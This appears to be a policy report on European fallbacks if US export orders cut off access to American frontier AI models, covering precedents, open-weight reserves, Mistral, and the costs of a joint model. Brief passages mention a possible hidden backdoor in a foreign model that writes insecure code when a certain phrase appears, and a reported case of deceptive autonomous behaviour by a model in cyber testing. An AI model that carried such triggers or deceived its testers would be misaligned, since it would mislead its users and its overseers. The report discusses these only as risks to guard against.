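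The pipeline dispute is the best historical evidence that European governments can resist the extraterritorial use of American export law if they act together. The European companies already had much of the equipment and knew how to make the rest, so their governments could order them to ship it, but a European government can't order an American lab to run a model. The precedent is more relevant to ASML, whose machines are in the Netherlands, although ASML needs a continuing supply of American parts, while the pipeline companies could make some of the disputed parts themselves.

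### Eurofighter and the cost of sharing

In the mid-1980s, the UK, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed to develop the Eurofighter together. France left the project in 1985 because it wanted a different aircraft and more control over the design, and it built the Rafale instead. The Eurofighter first flew in 1994 and entered service in 2003, about a decade later than its founders had hoped.

The partners divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, which protected jobs but complicated production. When Germany wanted to leave in 1992, the partners renegotiated and kept it in. The UK had planned to buy 232 aircraft but cut that to 160. British auditors reported in 2011 that the cost per aircraft had risen by 75%.

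Even so, the coalition survived changes of government and the end of the Cold War threat it had prepared for. Its members had already spent heavily, and leaving would have cost them more. This supports Leicht's advice that allies commit resources early.

The partners also control one another's exports. For years, Germany held up a British plan to sell more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia, and it dropped its objection only in January 2024. An alliance that developed a shared AI model would face similar disputes over who could use it, so its members should decide in advance whether one of them can block a sale.

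Buying a finished product can leave the buyer dependent on the seller. Gupta notes that India bought French Rafales without the source code for important systems, so it needs French permission to integrate its own weapons. But India owns the aircraft and can fly them during a dispute until it runs out of spare parts, a protection that a ministry renting a model from an American lab doesn't have.

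The Eurofighter comparison applies mainly to building a model together. Governments that jointly buy an existing commercial model don't have to share out factories or agree on a design, so they can avoid the worst delays. A fighter can also stay useful for 40 years, which gives its owners more time to recover from a late start than AI developers have.

### The cases compared

For the older cases, the last column refers to the technology in question instead of AI models.

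| Case | Promised | Delivered by late 2026 | Who could change the terms | Access guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US deal | Research, testing and investment | Suspension, then a partial revival | Either government | No |
| Stargate UK | Possible use of 8,000 chips, later 31,000 | Paused | OpenAI | No |
| Narvik | 230 MW and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 | Partly built, with Microsoft as main tenant | The companies | No |
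| UAE | 1 GW and nationwide ChatGPT | Chip licences in stages | Washington and OpenAI | No lasting guarantee |
| Saudi Arabia | American AI systems, with safeguards | Chip licences and data-centre deals | Washington | No published guarantee for new models |
| GPS | Free civilian signal | Degraded until 2000, accurate since | Washington | By policy, not contract |
| Galileo | Independent navigation | Service since 2016 | EU institutions and member states | Yes for open signals; members only for the secure one |
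| Encryption exports | Weaker products for foreigners | Broad exemption for allies in 2000 | Washington | Not until the rules changed |
| COCOM | Common limits on sales to the Soviet bloc | More than 40 years of coordination, with breaches | Members, by consensus | Not its purpose |
| Eurofighter | A shared fighter in the 1990s | Service from 2003, at higher cost | The four partners together | Yes for partners; exports subject to veto |

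## What to keep in reserve if access fails

No published deal guarantees access to frontier models, so governments should plan for losing it. A government can run open-weight models on compute in Europe, support a European developer whose models stay some months behind the frontier, or join other countries in building a frontier model. The open-weight option would cost a country tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while jointly building a frontier model might cost the participating countries $500 billion.

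### Open-weight models on European compute

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of open model weights and own enough inference capacity to run them, because a hosted service can close as easily as an American API. Most people download open weights from Hugging Face, an American company, so a ministry that waits for a crisis to download its copy may be too late.

The hardware needed depends on the model. Mistral Large 4, which the French company released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight current Nvidia chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips.

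An example shows what a medium-sized country might need for a model like Mistral's. It makes these rough assumptions:

- 40,000 public employees do work that can't wait.
- At any moment, 5% of them are receiving an answer at 50 tokens per second.
- One eight-chip server produces 5,000 tokens per second in total and costs $500,000.

Tokens needed: 40,000 × 5% × 50 = 100,000 per second

Servers needed: 100,000 ÷ 5,000 = 20

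A second set at another site brings the total to 40 servers, or 320 chips, for $20 million plus buildings and staff. Software agents that read case files all day might need ten times as much, or $200 million. Woodward and Rogoyski give a similar range, from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. In normal times, the servers can do routine work, such as translation, that can stop in an emergency.

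The government also needs local copies of the drivers and the software that runs the model, since Washington could stop American companies from supplying updates. Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes about five engineers per site, so two sites need about ten.

Testing is the easiest part of a fallback plan to neglect, but instructions written for one model often work less well on another. Barczentewicz found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could probably do most of the work he gives American models, but with more guidance and manual checking. A ministry should keep a few hundred real tasks with known good answers and run them on the fallback whenever the main model or the fallback changes. It should also do a full day's work on the fallback every few months to find problems these tasks won't reveal, such as missing passwords and untrained staff.

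### Relying on Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Europe would keep any copy it had stored, but either Beijing or Washington could make the next version harder to get or use.

In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the two.

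On 16 October China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register affected transfers since the announcement. Technology that is already public is exempt.

The proposal also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This exemption is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped a service even though no weights had left the company. European governments would benefit more from an exemption for weights, which Beijing wants to supervise. Ministries could run the weights at home, whereas few would send sensitive files to a service in China.

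So far, Beijing seems to want open releases to continue. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for them in an interview published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). By 22 October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

However, the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. A cyber agency needs a fallback that is good at finding flaws, and the better Chinese models get at it, the more reason Beijing has to withhold them.

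A Chinese model may also contain hidden faults. Running it on European machines keeps users' data out of China, but nobody can yet inspect a trillion parameters and rule out a fault such as writing insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Organisations should therefore limit what the model can access and have a second model or a person check the code it writes.

The United States might also object. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a dispute in July, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A technology association representing 179 founders and companies argued against restricting publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then said in a statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers that week.

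The association's letter distinguished between a service that a Chinese company controls and public weights that an organisation runs itself. Europe should press Washington to accept this distinction before asking for exemptions. Otherwise, a hospital that keeps a Chinese model for emergencies might fail an American check for ties to China and lose its place on the list.

A government can reduce these risks by storing models from at least two countries and saving each new release on the day it appears.

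### Mistral in late 2026

Mistral has made a mostly European reserve much more realistic. It released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and the weights on 29 October. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres and also runs it there as a service without depending on another cloud provider.

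Large 4 is level with the best Chinese open models in the published results, at least in coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project would accept a model's changes, it scored 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3% and GLM-5.3 at 17.8%. Mistral chose which benchmarks to show, but Large 4 doesn't lead on all of them. It scored 51% on a cyber index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind open models from DeepSeek (57%) and Xiaomi (56%).

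Mistral's Large 4 is still clearly behind the best closed models. Mistral reported that graders in a blind comparison of coding answers preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

Security teams can use Large 4 for some work that leading American models refuse. In one part of the cyber index, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. The Large 4 preview scored 82%, the best result of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Before releasing the weights, Mistral also gave state authorities and vetted partners a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities. European agencies can therefore get vetted access without depending on an American lab, although the model is weaker than Mythos.

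The reserve would still depend on one company, Mistral, which could change its licence, accept a foreign buyer or fall behind. Governments that pay Mistral should get a contractual right to the weights of each new version, including the one with fewer restrictions.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission is trying to support more than one European developer. In its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, European teams compete for time on the EU's public supercomputers to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Mistral's Large 4 already has two and a half times as many. A second capable developer would be a useful backup for Mistral, but computing time for one model doesn't fund the next one or bring in customers. Leicht describes the Commission's wider frontier AI initiative as a good idea that officials weakened until it had no real ambition.

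His objection to developers like Mistral goes beyond their budgets. He argues that a "fast-follower", a company that stays a few months behind the frontier, doesn't solve the problem whether or not the United States keeps its best models secret. If it does, a follower can't study or imitate them, and US labs' own AI agents will help those labs pull further ahead. If the models remain on sale, Europe is better off buying them.

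This leaves out short cutoffs like the one Europe experienced in June. A follower didn't need to match Fable 5 to be useful then, because it only had to keep essential work going for 18 days. Leicht's argument is much stronger against relying on a follower permanently. He also concedes that followers slightly weaken the American labs' bargaining power and let companies adapt a model to private data without sharing their methods.

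His warning that governments may push people towards an inferior national champion still applies. A ministry that had to write all its software with Large 4 would usually get worse code than it could buy. Governments can avoid this by paying Mistral to be ready, through reserved capacity and regular drills. On ordinary days staff would be free to use the best model, so Mistral would have to win that work on merit.

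### What a jointly built frontier model would cost

Leicht estimates that a group of democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. His main items are:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries to limit opposition | $80 billion |
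| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Rented compute and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Power and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht warns that his compute figures could be far off, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude. They imply a price of about $50–55 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $35 billion per gigawatt in Anthropic's long-term contracts. He expects the project to pay more because it would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

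Spread evenly over four years, Leicht's estimate of $500 billion comes to $125 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Governments could borrow that much. But Anthropic signed long-term contracts worth slightly more than $500 billion in 11 months. The project would finish with roughly the capacity that Anthropic has at the end of 2026. It would need less capacity than a commercial lab at first, because it would have few customers, but the estimate still looks more likely to be too low than too high.

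### The obstacles Leicht sees

Chips are the hardest part, because Washington could block their export. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby for the sales. If that failed, he would have the coalition threaten to withhold lithography machines, materials and perhaps South Korean memory. He considers this very risky, because Europe would use up its leverage to protect the project.

The timing is also bad for the coalition, because a chip ban would stop the project's growth long before an embargo on new ASML machines hurt anyone in the United States. The threat would be much stronger if South Korea joined.

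**Talent** would have to come mainly from the American labs. Leicht's budget covers about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, and a technical staff of 3,000. Knowledge now spreads between the labs when people change jobs and bring methods with them. He expects this to work less well as the labs divide up their work and keep more of it secret.

The project would also need AI agents to write code and run experiments. Until its own model was good enough, it would have to buy these agents from the companies it wanted to catch up with, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for frontier AI development.

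Even a good model would need customers, and Leicht thinks members might have to make their companies use it, which would be harmful if it were worse than the American ones. The project would also have to survive elections and US attempts to split off members. If all went well, it might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch, but Leicht doesn't expect anyone to try.

### The Oxford Martin blueprint

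*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is much more hopeful. The Oxford Martin School published the paper, whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It argues that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", could together produce competitive frontier models. They would pool compute, specialised data and early training work, and sell reliable AI to industries that need to trust and control it.

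The two plans differ mainly in four assumptions:

| Question | Abecassis and colleagues | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough compute? | Existing, planned and reachable capacity is probably enough to produce frontier models in the next few years | Members must build 5–6 gigawatts of new capacity |
| Why would researchers come? | An inspiring vision with proper funding | The same, plus pay that matches the American labs' |
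| Must the project match the labs' scale? | Partly, since well-chosen research bets can make up for some of it | Yes, because only one method has been shown to work |
| What makes it worth having? | Tracking the frontier, and perhaps passing it | Only reaching the frontier |

On compute, Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment, so the plans differ less than they first appear to. Building one good model costs far less than building a better one every few months.

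The evidence on talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. But that count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years in California, and it doesn't show how many of those who left would return.

Pooling compute across borders is becoming easier. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the research behind the blueprint, point to methods that let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. They caution that the newest of these methods haven't been demonstrated at the scale of the largest models, and that pooling doesn't give the members any more chips.

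They support their argument for a say in training by citing the UK AI Security Institute, which in July described worrying autonomous and deceptive behaviour by Mythos 5 in cyber testing. But members would influence only their own model, and American models would still affect them.

### What cheaper training changes

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, and recent progress has probably been faster. Even at the older rate, after six halvings in four years, matching today's best model would take one sixty-fourth of the compute it takes now.

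Large 4 shows how little hardware a follower now needs. Suppose its training took 90 days, and that each chip could do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in the old Diffusion Rule. At Leicht's figure for power use per chip, the cluster would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what his project would need.

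This supports the blueprint's claim that pooled European compute could produce a strong model, but not the hope of overtaking the American labs, because those labs also benefit from better algorithms and can run far more experiments to find them.

Leicht's cost estimate doesn't fall much either, because he already assumes that the final training run is a small part of the cost and that most of the compute goes to experiments, AI agents and other training. If algorithms matter more than the size of that run, experienced researchers are worth even more, and the project depends more on poaching them.

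Cheaper training therefore improves the case for a follower much more than the case for a joint frontier project. An alliance could still test the blueprint's assumptions at modest cost by training a model the size of Large 4 across two or three countries. The 7 megawatts needed would cost about $400 million at Leicht's price per gigawatt. Before members were asked for $500 billion, a successful run would show that they could share chips, data and decisions.

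### Planning for different cutoffs

The right substitute depends on what Washington restricts. An order broader than the one in June would leave fewer choices.

| What stops | First substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One lab's newest models | The same lab's older models | Only a small loss for most users |
| All of one lab's models | Another American lab | A second order could follow |
| All American models | Open-weight models on European clouds | Every organisation needs the same capacity at once |
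| American models, cloud services and chip support | The state's own reserve | Machines become less reliable over time |

Buying the same model through two cloud companies doesn't protect against any of these. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June the models disappeared from the major cloud platforms too, because the order bound Anthropic itself.

### The first day

Hospitals should switch their clinical tools to a local model within minutes, without waiting for legal advice. Every organisation also has to find the AI agents that stopped halfway through a task. An agent might have cancelled an old appointment without booking the new one, or paid only half of a list of invoices. Agents should therefore log each step, so a person or another model can finish the job.

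By the afternoon, a crisis team should know which models, users and countries the order covers. The lab should have filed the licence application it prepared in advance, and the government should have asked Washington to exempt the agencies on its list. Ministries can spend the first day moving urgent work to the best model still on sale.

If no American model is available, the government will have to ration the reserve. The one in the example serves 40,000 people, perhaps a tenth of a medium-sized country's public desk workers. Ministers should agree in advance that emergency services, hospitals, benefit payments and cyber defence come first. Otherwise, the capacity will go to whichever department lobbies hardest.

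### The first month

In the first week after access fails, the government should activate contracts for extra capacity on European clouds. It needs to sign these contracts in advance because banks and manufacturers will want the same chips. Staff should check a sample of the fallback model's output every day, since a weaker model can make convincing mistakes.

If access fails, the cyber agency can't fully replace a model like Mythos 5.2 with an open-weight one, so it should focus on getting known flaws patched faster. It can also use Large 4 to confirm which of those flaws attackers could exploit. Meanwhile, allies that had agreed on a joint response would hold their consultations.

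If access returns, users should test the model before they switch back. Fable 5's new filter, for example, could have broken a coding tool that had worked in early June.

After 30 days, the government could use any step-in rights in its hosting contract and start preparing the site for open-weight models.

### The first year

A government should decide in advance when to stop treating a cutoff as temporary. Ninety days is a reasonable limit. After that, the government would sign longer contracts with other suppliers, retrain staff and adapt an open model to its own language and procedures. Woodward and Rogoyski say this adaptation costs less than $10 million per model.

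The reserve also gets older. If it started six months behind the frontier and no better open model appeared, it would be about a year and a half behind by the end of the first year. A European developer matters most in this situation, because Mistral could keep releasing new versions even if Beijing had stopped Chinese releases, provided it could still get chips.

If a cutoff lasted a year, governments that now refuse to spend $500 billion on a joint frontier model might reconsider, but they would be starting without secure access to American chips or AI agents. A tested partnership, a list of willing researchers and sites with power would help them more than a plan on paper.

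### Bargaining with a fallback

A fallback helps Europe negotiate by giving it weeks or months to reach a deal. Without one, a government whose hospitals are failing has to accept almost any terms within hours. Barczentewicz argues that others have less leverage over Europe if it can supply its own "good enough" AI.

A reserve can deter deliberate pressure, but not an unintended cutoff. Officials who restrict a model over a security flaw may not consider Europe at all, so the reserve would reduce the damage without making the restriction less likely.

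An open-weight reserve would leave Europe less money to spend on access, as critics fairly point out, but the amounts make this a minor problem. Ten countries spending $200 million each would pay $2 billion once, while European governments might spend $7.2 billion a year on frontier AI. Labs also tend to treat customers better when those customers can leave, although a lab might offer less to one that seems ready to do so.

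A joint frontier model, by contrast, would cost $125 billion a year, about 17 times as much as those purchases. Its members would also need their supply-chain leverage to protect its chip supply, so they could hardly use that leverage to ask Washington for guaranteed access at the same time. Governments should therefore fund the reserve now and keep the joint model as an option.

Barczentewicz also points out that data centres in Europe can serve both aims, since they can run European models and attract American labs, but the same chip can't do both at once. A site leased to a lab counts towards the reserve only if the host can take it over quickly, so the state still needs some servers of its own from the first day.

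The fallback can affect a negotiation only if the other side knows about it. A government can publish the results of its drills, such as how many hospitals switched models within ten minutes, and announce its 90-day limit. The lab would then know when it might lose the customer for good, which gives it a reason to press Washington before that date. The government should keep secret which services failed the drill, because attackers could use that information.
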